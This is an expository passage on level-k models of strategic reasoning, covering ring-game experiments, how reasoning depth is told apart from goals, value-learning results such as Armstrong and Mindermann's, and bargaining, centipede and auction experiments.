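Changing player 4's payoffs is an exclusion restriction, meaning variation that can change what the other players expect while leaving their own payoffs untouched. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, ran a similar experiment in which player 3 had these payoffs:

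| Player 3's action | Player 4 chooses a | Player 4 chooses b | Player 4 chooses c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| b | 14 | 8 | 36 |
| c | 6 | 24 | 28 |

Player 4's dominant action is b in the first ring and c in the second. A player 3 who works this out chooses c in the first ring and b in the second. A player 3 who never looks at player 4's payoffs faces the same decision twice and has no reason to change. They might believe that player 4 picks at random or always picks a, but under either belief their choice stays the same from one ring to the other. Kneeland therefore needs no anchor, only the assumption that people ignore the payoffs of players further around the ring than their reasoning reaches.

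Player 2 has to follow the chain one link further to see that anything has changed, and player 1 two links further. Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also held the second-order belief, and 22% held at least the third-order belief as well. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the share at each order:

| Order of rationality | Positions where the person responds to the change | Share of people |
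| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No consistent pattern | 7% |
| First | 4 | 22% |
| Second | 4 and 3 | 27% |
| Third | 4, 3 and 2 | 22% |
| Fourth or higher | All four | 22% |

These people look more sophisticated than those in most level-k studies. Jin found a very similar distribution and suggests that special features of ring games may be responsible. This is plausible, since people who see linked payoff tables are likely to trace the links. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn more generally that the choice of game can affect the order of rationality an experimenter finds, and propose a modified ring game to deal with this.

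The method also depends on people choosing consistently. If someone chooses differently in two identical decisions, through carelessness or indifference, the difference looks like a response to player 4's payoffs. When Jin required all eight choices to match a pattern exactly, 63% of people matched none of the rational patterns, even though they chose player 4's dominant action in both rings. Allowing one mismatch cut this share to 15%, but it also assigned a level to about 6% of simulated players who chose at random.

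Orders of rationality and levels are also different quantities, as Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) show in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*. In Nagel's game, a rational player never guesses above 67, and one who also believes the others are rational never guesses above 44. The limit is 30 at the third order and 20 at the fourth, so the level-2 guess of 22 is consistent with anything up to third-order rationality. A person could also guess 22 on a hunch that the average will be 33, with no view about how anyone else thinks. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that the distribution of levels in this game, or in the 11–20 game, provides no information about how far people reason about one another's rationality.

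### Asking people what they expect

When two depths of reasoning lead to the same action, an experimenter can ask people what they expect others to do. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* with 394 students who played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. Two defectors earned 25 each, and two cooperators earned 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the group. After every round there was a 75% chance of another.

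At the start of each game, the students chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as "always defect" or "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). In the first and last of 25 games, they also estimated what percentage of others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. In the first game, Gill and Rosokha asked for these estimates only after the students had chosen a strategy, so that the question could not affect the choice.

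In Gill and Rosokha's model, a level-0 player picks one of the ten strategies at random. A level-1 player therefore expects 10% of people to choose each strategy, and a level-2 player expects people to choose strategies that do well against that even mixture. When mutual cooperation pays only 32, always defecting is the best response to the even mixture. A level-2 player may therefore expect people to always defect, and the best response to that is also to always defect. Level-1 and level-2 students can thus make the same choice, so we can't tell them apart from that choice alone.

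One student who chose to always defect expected half of the others to do the same and half to play a harsher form of tit for tat. Gill and Rosokha needed those beliefs, which fit neither level, to know that this student was not a level-k reasoner.

People rarely match a model exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed a margin of error in both beliefs and strategies. Almost nobody fits either level when the margin is tiny, and most people fit both when it is large. They chose the margin that put the most people at exactly one level. That margin allowed a loss of 11% to 12% of the best possible payoff.

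| Beliefs and strategy fit | First game | 25th game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with stated beliefs, a third of the students in the first game could have been at either level. Gill and Rosokha then assigned each of these students to the level that best fit their beliefs. This put 42% of students at level 1 and 28% at level 2 in the first game, and 29% and 37% in the last. Which level was more common at the start therefore depends on how one treats the unclear cases. Both methods show people moving from level 1 to level 2 with experience.

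Stated beliefs are useful but imperfect evidence about depth. Many students in the first game gave every strategy a probability close to 10%, which is what a level-1 player believes, but someone with no opinion might write the same. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects also often failed to act on the beliefs they stated.

### Unable to think further, or seeing no reason to

As Alaoui and Penta's theory implies, a person who acts at level 2 may have reached a limit or may simply expect others to stop at level 1. If a is the number of steps a person can manage and b is the level the person expects of the other player, the person acts at level

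min(a, b + 1).

Jin assumes that people facing an opponent too deep for them reason as far as they can. Under this assumption, someone who can reason at most two steps and thinks the opponent is at level 4 acts at level 2. Standard level-k and cognitive hierarchy models exclude such a person because they assume that everyone thinks others are shallower. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) study players who believe their opponent can reason further than they can, and propose a way to identify them.

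Jin separates the two kinds of level-2 player by changing what each player sees. In a ring of three people, Ann's earnings depend on what Bob does, Bob's depend on what Charlie does, and Charlie has a dominant action. Ann chooses well when she takes Bob's or Charlie's place, but not in her own. She may be unable to follow the chain as far as Charlie, or she may follow it easily but doubt that Bob will.

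Suppose Bob now sees Charlie's choice before making his own. Ann no longer needs to trust Bob to predict Charlie, only to respond sensibly to the choice he sees. She still has to work through the same three best responses. If she now chooses well, her earlier failure came from her beliefs about Bob, whereas if she still fails, the limit is her own reasoning.

Jin's 184 Berkeley students played four-person versions of both kinds of ring, making 24 decisions with no feedback and 60 seconds per decision. When everyone moved at once, about 55% of choices in player 2's position were correct. This rose to about 68% when player 3 could see player 4's choice first, so doubts about others' reasoning seem to explain some of the failures. But about 78% of choices were correct in player 3's position in the simultaneous rings, which requires the same trust in others but one less step of reasoning. The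 comparison is rough because the payoffs differed between the games, but it suggests that the extra step itself was too hard for some people.

Jin then sorted the students individually:

| Level in the simultaneous rings | Limited by ability | Limited by beliefs | Other or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 (50 people) | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Level 3 (39 people) | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Roughly half of the students at each level had reached the limit of their ability. A separate test of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers supports this split at level 2, where students limited by their beliefs did much better than those limited by ability. At level 3 the difference was not significant, perhaps because nearly everyone at that level did well on the puzzles.

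The number of students limited by ability could be higher than this, because following how Bob responds to a choice he can see is probably easier than imagining what he thinks about a choice he can't see. Some of the students whom Jin counts as limited by beliefs may be able to do only the first. The number could also be lower, since a student who reached their limit in 60 seconds for a modest payment might reason further with more time or a larger payment.

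The distinction matters when predicting how the same person will behave in a new setting. A person limited by beliefs will reason further against an opponent who seems cleverer, while a person limited by ability will not. Even if each person's ability were fixed, their level could change with their opinion of the other players, which may be one reason why depth measured in one game is a poor guide to depth in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014), a later version of the study that Crawford and colleagues discussed, found no correlation between people's levels in two families of games.

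Suppose two main-road drivers both brake for cars joining from the ramp. One never thinks about what the ramp driver expects, while the other does but has concluded that most ramp drivers merge without giving way. Both then meet a ramp driver who is clearly watching the traffic and preparing to give way. The first driver brakes again and the second holds speed. An observer who had seen only the earlier merges could not have predicted this difference, and one who assumed that both drivers always reason one step might think the second was just in more of a hurry.

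## Why goals and depth can trade off

When an observer knows neither what a person wants nor how many steps they reason, a single action can be consistent with opposite goals. This can happen even with two people, two actions and two possible goals.

### Going Left

A person and an opponent each go Left or Right without seeing what the other does. The opponent wants to avoid the person, and both the person and the observer know this. The person wants either to meet the opponent or to avoid them, and the observer doesn't know which. Level-0 players go Right in both roles. The person goes Left.

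If the person reasons one step, they expect the opponent to go Right. Someone who wanted to meet would go Right too, so this person must want to avoid the opponent.

If the person reasons two steps, they expect a level-1 opponent, who expects the person to go Right and so goes Left. The person also goes Left, so they must want to meet the opponent.

If the person reasons three steps, they expect a level-2 opponent, who expects a level-1 person. What a level-1 person does depends on their goal. If they want to meet the opponent, they go Right, so the level-2 opponent goes Left to avoid them, and the level-3 person goes Left to meet the opponent. If they want to avoid the opponent, they go Left, so the level-2 opponent goes Right, and the level-3 person goes Left to stay clear. Both goals predict Left, so the observer learns nothing about the person's goal.

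| Person's level | Wants to meet | Wants to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right | Left |
| 2 | Left | Right |
| 3 | Left | Left |
| 4 | Right | Right |

From level 5 the pattern repeats.

The predictions for levels 3 and 4 assume that the person thinks the opponent knows the person's goal. Suppose instead that the person thinks the opponent believes the person wants to avoid them. The imagined level-2 opponent then goes Right whatever the person really wants, so a level-3 person goes Left only if they want to avoid the opponent. If the person thinks the opponent believes the person wants to meet, a level-3 person goes Left only if they do want to meet. These beliefs don't affect the predictions for levels 1 and 2, because the chain of reasoning ends before anyone has to predict a person with a goal.

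Among the first four levels, four explanations fit: avoiding at level 1, meeting at level 2, and either goal at level 3. The observer can rule out level 4 but not either goal. If levels 1 and 2 are equally common, seeing the person go Left doesn't make either goal more likely than before. Watching the person face an opponent who wants to meet would rule out some of these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a similar puzzle in poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds a pair of tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because she is going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because she is going by his confidence. Her call doesn't reveal which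 of these opposite goals she has, because the two explanations also differ in how she reads Bob.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person in a very general way, as a planner p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner covers everything that links what the person wants to what they do, including depth of reasoning, habits and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

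Their first premise is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. They also describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy whatsoever:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person who went Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores rewards and produces π | 0 for everything | They want nothing and go Left anyway |
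| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | They like going Left for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | They hate going Left and always do what they hate most |

The premise is true, but only because Armstrong and Mindermann count every function from rewards to policies as a planner. The level-k family is far smaller, with one planner for each level once the anchor is fixed. Anyone above level 0 does what best serves their goal, given what they expect others to do. This excludes people who ignore their goals or act against them, but not someone who simply likes going Left, since that person goes Left at every level from 1 up. The observer in the example avoided that explanation by considering only two goals.

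The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an observer can identify goals when only depth is unknown, because the answer depends on the game. The observer can't identify them in the meet-or-avoid game. But suppose going Left also costs a $3 toll. If meeting or avoiding the opponent were worth only $2 to the person, no belief about the opponent could justify paying it. Someone who pays must therefore value meeting or avoiding the opponent at $3 or more, at any depth from 1 up and from any anchor. The observer still can't tell which of the two the person wants.

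*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose we delete every action that is not a best response to any belief, then every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions, and so on. A level-k player's action always survives k rounds of deletion, whatever the anchor. A free anchor can therefore explain a lot, but it can't explain someone paying more for an outcome than it is worth to them.

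A small family of planners gives definite answers partly because it excludes some possible explanations. In one of Cohen and Li's examples, conditions are good with probability 3/4, and only player 1 can see whether they are. Player 1 takes part exactly when they are good. Player 2 can stay out, for a payoff of 0, or enter. Entering gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 takes part. If player 1 is absent, entering gives player 2 −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones.

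A player 2 who reasons at least two steps realises that player 1 is absent only when conditions are bad. Entering is then worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so player 2 stays out whatever anchor they start from. A level-1 player 2 enters if they expect player 1 to take part at least two-thirds of the time regardless of conditions. An observer who considered only level-k models would conclude that anyone who enters reasons one step.

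But Cohen and Li study "cursed" players, who predict how often others will act but neglect what those actions reveal. Such a player expects player 1 to be absent a quarter of the time and values entering in that case at the average payoff of −2. To this player, entering seems worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4, however many steps the player reasons. Many bidders in auction experiments make this kind of mistake, so the observer's conclusion about depth could easily be wrong.

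### More environments

The second premise is that watching the person in more environments removes only some of the ambiguity. If a person always acts optimally, an observer who sees them in enough different environments can rule out reward functions that fit their behavior in only a few. But Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so more observation would add nothing. A planner that ignores rewards can produce whatever the person does in each new environment.

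This matters for a machine that acts on what it infers. Its regret is how much worse it does, by the person's own standards, than the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half of the worst possible regret.

The level-k family is more promising here too. If a person always reasons the same number of steps from the same anchor, each new game tests the same short list of explanations, and some will be ruled out. But Georganas and colleagues found that people's depth often changes between games, and an observer who allows a new depth in every game learns much less from seeing more games.

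### Simpler explanations

The third premise is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually choose when too many fit, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can be run to produce π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few extra lines, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.

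The argument works only if the true pair is noticeably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that a full account of human biases would have to be very detailed, explaining, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of trying have not produced a simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes.

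These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complicated, but it could still be the simplest pair that fits human behaviour, which is complicated as well. That depends on whether the true pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. If people's behaviour really does come from wanting things and planning badly for them, describing the wants and the bad planning might be the shortest way to generate it.

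Another of their results doesn't depend on this. Every pair of planner and reward function has a mirror image, which negates the reward function and reverses how the planner pursues it. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and a program that picks the lowest number needs no more code than one that picks the highest. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants to meet and acts competently from someone who wants to avoid meeting and gets every choice backwards.

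Extra rules about simplicity don't help much. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't rule out using the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the other half. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Within the level-k family, choosing the simplest explanation gives an unreliable answer. The explanation with the fewest steps is that the person who went Left reasons one step and wants to avoid the other person. This is wrong for every level-2 person who wants to meet, and level 2 was common in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment.

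### When the anchor is unknown too

So far, the observer has known that level-0 players go Right. The usual assumption is that they choose at random, though *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) reports that few studies have checked this. That assumption doesn't help the observer in the meet-or-avoid game, because a level-1 person who expects the opponent to go each way half the time has no reason to prefer either side, whether their goal is to meet or avoid. The observer therefore needs a different assumption about level-0 players, and a source for it.

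Suppose the observer sees the person go Left and knows that the person reasons one step, but doesn't know whether level-0 players go Left or Right. If level-0 players go Right, the person wants to avoid the other player. If level-0 players go Left, the person wants to meet the other player. The observer therefore can't infer the goal, even though they know the person's depth.

Reversing the anchor reverses every prediction in the earlier table, so each combination of goal and level predicts Left from exactly one anchor:

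| Person's level | Anchor needed if they want to meet | Anchor needed if they want to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Left | Right |
| 2 | Right | Left |
| 3 | Right | Right |
| 4 | Left | Left |

If the observer can choose any anchor, both goals fit at every level. This is the full ambiguity of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it arises even with ordinary level-k players and a single unknown anchor. If the observer can also choose a different anchor for each game, each new game adds an unknown as well as an observation.

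A theory of how anchors carry over between games would prevent this. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested the natural candidate, that level-0 players respond only to how the options are labelled. If so, the same labels should produce the same anchor in games of coordination, discoordination and hide-and-seek. They derived predictions that did not depend on which labels stood out, and the predictions failed. They also showed that a researcher looking for a plausible level-k model that fits the main patterns in hide-and-seek data is quite likely to find one even if the theory is wrong. Crawford, who had proposed such a model with Iriberri, responded in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*.

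In auctions, it isn't clear what the anchor should be. In the experiment in *Going... going... wrong* (2021), the level-k model predicted bids poorly, and people asked to explain their bids almost never mentioned step-by-step reasoning about others. The paper suggests the lack of an obvious anchor as one explanation.

Another approach is to restrict which behaviours may count as level 0. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) explores which behaviours could qualify. Such a restriction could rule out those that already involve reasoning about other players, but it probably wouldn't help in the meet-or-avoid game, since going Left out of habit takes no more strategic thought than going Right.

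The same problem arises with no other players at all. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose between pairs of options without always thinking carefully. If q is the probability of choosing A over B, the model is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = β·(v_A − v_B) + η.

Here v_A and v_B are the values of the options, β measures how much the person attends to them, and η is a default pull towards A unrelated to value. Suppose someone chooses A 73% of the time, which makes the left side about 1, and that β = 1. Then A could be better by 3 with η = −2, or B could be better by 3 with η = 4. Both explanations fit perfectly, and more choices between A and B can't separate them.

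The default has the same effect here as the free anchor. If the observer can safely assume that there is no default (η = 0), they can infer from the choices that A is better, because attention can't be negative, but they still can't infer how much better.

### What the observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone cannot establish. Economists make one when they assume that people in experiments want the money. Rawat and Rust discuss a similar case in tennis. If a server wants only to win the game (winning is worth 1 and losing 0), a researcher can infer the server's beliefs from the serves, given some further restrictions on those beliefs.

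People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by saying that people share normative assumptions. We would normally work out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they think even this relies on many assumptions about people. A machine could try to copy the assumptions we share, but we don't share them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that the order of questions can change people's judgements about their own values.

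Perhaps a machine could instead learn from data how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people walking around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time, with and without random errors. A neural network learned how they planned, on the assumption that each person plans the same way on every grid.

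That assumption alone isn't enough, because of the mirror-image problem. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additions. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 grids on which it was told the rewards. In the other, it was told no rewards but started out as a nearly optimal planner. They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward one could collect by acting on the inferred goals:

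| How the method treats the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Learns it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with something extra to rule out the mirror image. It was also less accurate than using the correct planner, because a neural network only approximates planning. For people who planned perfectly, an exact model recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered under 90%. For short-sighted people who made no random errors, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect planning.

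On new grids, the version that recovered 2.6% of the reward correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. An observer who chose the version with more accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

Paul Christiano explained why this can happen in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do in any situation. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thinks even this is wide open. A perfect prediction of the person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and accurate prediction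 doesn't provide one. Christiano therefore treats this error model as an essential part of the problem.

In the meet-or-avoid game, suppose the person goes Left and runs into a level-1 opponent, who also went Left. If the person wanted to meet, going Left was right, and a machine acting for them should do the same. If they wanted to avoid the opponent and reasoned only one step, going Left was a mistake, and the machine should go Right. Even a perfect prediction that the person will go Left doesn't determine which move the machine should make.

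Christiano accepts that goal inference can work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which he contrasts with designing a city. A motorway merge is a very narrow domain, so his argument is less worrying there, but the model of errors must still correctly describe how drivers predict one another.

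When the observer knows the error, it can even make the person's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger one. Limited depth can help in the same way. If the observer knows the anchor and knows that a person reasons one or two steps, a single move reveals that person's goal, whereas someone who reasons three steps goes Left whether they want to meet or to avoid.

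## Experiments in which kindness or caution looks like shallow reasoning

Behavioural economists have been choosing between goals and depth of reasoning as explanations of people's behaviour since at least the early 1990s. In several well-known games, people give money away or pay more than they seem to need to. Some researchers concluded that people want something besides money, while others concluded that people want only money but don't think far enough ahead.

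### Generous offers in bargaining

Two players have up to three rounds to divide $5.00. Player 1 proposes a split. If player 2 refuses, the amount drops to $2.50 and player 2 makes the next proposal. If player 1 refuses that, the amount drops to $1.25 and player 1 makes a final proposal. If player 2 refuses again, neither player gets anything.

Players who want only money can solve this by backward induction, working backward from the last round. In round 3, player 2 would accept almost nothing, so player 1 would get about $1.25. In round 2, player 2 would therefore have to offer $1.25, which would leave $1.25 for player 2. So in round 1, player 1 needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer, Johnson and colleagues, 1993) gives this equilibrium for the game.

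People usually offer more. They may want to be fair, or they may fear that a partner who feels cheated will refuse out of revenge. But consider a selfish player 1 who looks only one round ahead. This player imagines player 2 keeping the whole $2.50 in round 2, and offers $2.50 to prevent it. That is exactly half of the $5.00, so a fair-minded person and a selfish, short-sighted one can make the same offer. (Depth here mixes planning depth with strategic depth, as in chess.)

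Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had people play against each other and against a computer that the players knew would play the equilibrium. The researchers then taught people backward induction and had them play against the computer again.

| Opponent | Average offer |
| --- | --- |
| Another person | $2.11 |
| Computer | $1.84 |
| Computer, after training | $1.22 |

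People have little reason to be fair to a computer, and this one would not reject $1.25 to punish a low offer. If fairness and fear of punishment fully explained the high offers, offers to the computer should have been close to $1.25. They fell by only 27 cents, and training then lowered them by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness caused some of it.

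The exact shares are uncertain. In *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, Crawford (2015) reads the same study as showing roughly half revenge motives and half cognitive limits. In *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, Crawford (2006) explains that replacing a person with a computer may remove both concern for the partner and uncertainty about how the partner will respond, and may change how people think about the game. Some of the 27 cents may therefore be unrelated to fairness. But people who felt they were taking the experimenters' money might have stayed generous even to a computer. Training might also have led people to think the experimenters wanted them to offer $1.25.

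In the published version, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) also report that when trained people bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, or about $1.68. The trained players understood the equilibrium, but they may have expected an untrained partner to refuse it.

The experiment also recorded what people looked at before deciding. The screen hid each round's amount in a box that opened when the player moved the cursor onto it. Anyone working out the equilibrium needs the amounts for rounds 2 and 3, whether they care only about money or also about fairness. According to Crawford, 19% of the untrained people who played each other never opened the round 2 box, and 10% never opened the round 3 box, so those people weren't using backward induction, whatever their goals. Untrained players spent 60% to 75% of their looking time on round 1 and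 only 5% to 10% on round 3, and they mostly moved forwards through the rounds. After training, they mostly started at the end and worked back. People who looked more often at the later rounds made offers slightly closer to equilibrium.

These records are imperfect evidence of how deeply people reasoned. Somebody determined to split the money evenly has no use for the later boxes, so they might leave them closed because of their goal. But before training, people searched in much the same way against the computer, when they had less reason to want an even split. This makes it more likely that they hadn't thought about the later rounds. People could also have memorised the amounts in any order and done all their reasoning afterwards, but they probably didn't, since they could not take notes and kept reopening the boxes.

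Look-ups can also provide evidence about goals. Crawford describes 18 games in which players looked up their own payoffs and their partner's separately. A player who keeps comparing the two payoffs for the same outcome is probably thinking about fairness. One who compares the partner's payoffs across the partner's different actions is probably trying to predict what the partner will do.

An observer who assumed that players look ahead fully would have attributed the whole 86-cent gap between $2.11 and $1.25 to fairness or fear of revenge, and would have predicted no gap against a computer. Crawford makes the general point that preferences inferred by assuming equilibrium will predict behaviour in other games only by coincidence.

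### Passing in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of some money, which ends the game, or to pass. Suppose the game has four moves, and the shares start at 40 cents and 10 cents and double with every pass. If nobody takes, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60. At the last move, player 2 does better by taking $3.20 than by passing for $1.60. Player 1 should therefore take at the third move. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so in equilibrium player 1 takes the 40 cents immediately.

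McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that nobody took at the first move in the first round of their four-move game. Those games most often ended at the third move (38%), while games in the six-move version most often ended at the fifth (34%).

McKelvey and Palfrey explain passing in terms of players' goals, but their explanation works even if very few people are kind. In their model, players believe there is a small chance, estimated at about 5%, that the other player is an altruist who always passes. A selfish player who believes this can gain by passing early and taking later. Imitating an altruist can be profitable even against another selfish player, who may then pass in the hope of taking more next time, according to Engineering & Science (1994), a Caltech magazine. So most of the people who pass may be selfish and fully understand the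 game.

Level-k models explain passing without any altruists. Suppose level-0 players take or pass at random at each move. In the four-move example, selfish players then do the following:

| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at move 4 |
| 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
| 3 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 2 |
| 4 | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 |

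A level-1 player 1 expects to earn $1.90 on average by always passing, compared with 40 cents by taking at once, so they always pass, as an altruist would. If player 1 is at level 2 or 3 and player 2 is at level 1 or 2, the game ends at the third move, as it most often did in the experiment.

In a 1996 experiment, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey changed the payoffs so that wanting a fair outcome was no longer a reason to pass. The total stayed at $3.20, split evenly at the first move and more unequally after each pass. Someone who wants a fair outcome should take at once, and so should a selfish person who uses backward induction. But player 1 passed in 72% of first-round games with six moves and 63% of those with ten. Limited reasoning or error explains this better than fairness does, although someone who wanted the other player to have more than half might also pass.

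Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, compared the two explanations by testing level-k against a quantal response equilibrium with some altruists added. They used first-round data from several experiments, before players could learn. Their working paper concluded that level-k predicted better throughout. The published version, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), reports that level-k models generally do better when the total payoff grows, but the model with altruists does better when the total is constant.

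It is odd that including altruists improves the model's fit in the games where passing creates no extra money for anyone. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, an altruist is anyone who always passes, so the estimated share of altruists may include people who passed because they were confused. If so, the better fit is poor evidence of kindness.

In *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, Garcia-Pola, Iriberri and Kovarik (2020) used many different centipede games, chosen to separate the proposed explanations for passing. No single model explained everybody, but level-k and quantal response equilibrium, each fitting different people, together explained most of the choices that departed from equilibrium. They found that models based on preferences played a negligible part. This is stronger evidence than a better fit to a few older games, because the games were designed for the comparison. For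 anonymous players in a laboratory, then, passing usually reflects limited depth of reasoning or noise rather than kindness.

### Overbidding in auctions

In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders each know what the item is worth to them, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, bidders who care only about their average earnings bid half their value, but people in experiments usually bid more.

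Suppose a bidder values an item at $60 and faces an opponent who bids half of what the item is worth to them. A $30 bid earns the most on average. A cautious bidder will pay more for a better chance of winning, and if this bidder's utility grows with the square root of the gain, the best bid is $40. A bidder who isn't cautious but enjoys winning as much as gaining an extra $20 will also bid $40. The $40 bid therefore has at least two explanations based on goals, and we can't tell from the bid alone which is right.

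Strategic depth is no help here. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids from $0 to $100 wins with probability b/100 by bidding b. With a value of v, the average gain is

(v − b)·b/100,

which is highest at b = v/2. A level-2 bidder expects the opponent to bid half of their value, so a bid of b (up to $50) wins with probability b/50, and the best bid is again v/2. Every level from 1 up makes the equilibrium bid. As Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, acknowledge, this limits what their level-k model can explain, because most experiments on this kind of auction used evenly spread values.

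In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them does best by bidding exactly that amount, whatever the others do. Neither caution nor reasoning at level 1 or above gives them a reason to bid more, yet people do. Enjoyment of winning could explain this. Crawford and Iriberri suspect that people overbid in some second-price auctions because they know they won't have to pay their own bid and underestimate the danger of winning at too high a price. Such bidders would be misunderstanding the rules rather than misjudging other bidders.

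Level-k works best in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a private estimate of its worth. The winner is usually someone whose estimate was too high, and bidders who forget this tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A level-1 bidder usually bids too much because they think the others bid at random, so winning seems to carry no information about the others' estimates. Researchers have applied risk aversion mainly to private-value auctions, and its effects in common-value auctions are poorly understood.

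| Auction | Risk aversion | Joy of winning | Level-k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price, private values, evenly spread | Explains overbidding | Explains overbidding | Doesn't |
| First-price, private values, unevenly spread | Explains overbidding | Explains overbidding | Explains some of it |
| Second-price, private values | Doesn't | Explains overbidding | Doesn't |
| Common values | Unclear | Could contribute | Explains overbidding |

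To study auctions with uneven private values, Crawford and Iriberri used data from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, whose bidders had values such as 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Goeree and colleagues had attributed the overbidding to risk aversion or joy of winning. A level-k model with 65% of people at level 1 fitted the data better than quantal response equilibrium. But Crawford and Iriberri deliberately left risk aversion and joy of winning out of both models, so they did not test level-k against the full goal-based explanation. The level-1 bid also differs from the equilibrium bid only at the value 12, so much of the better fit probably comes from the less common types in the model and from how it handles errors.

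For common-value auctions, Crawford and Iriberri mainly compared level-k with a model of "cursed" bidders, who, like the players Cohen and Li study, neglect what others' bids reveal. Level-k fitted better in two of three datasets and slightly worse in the third. Both models explain overbidding by mistaken beliefs, so the comparison provides little evidence about bidders' goals.

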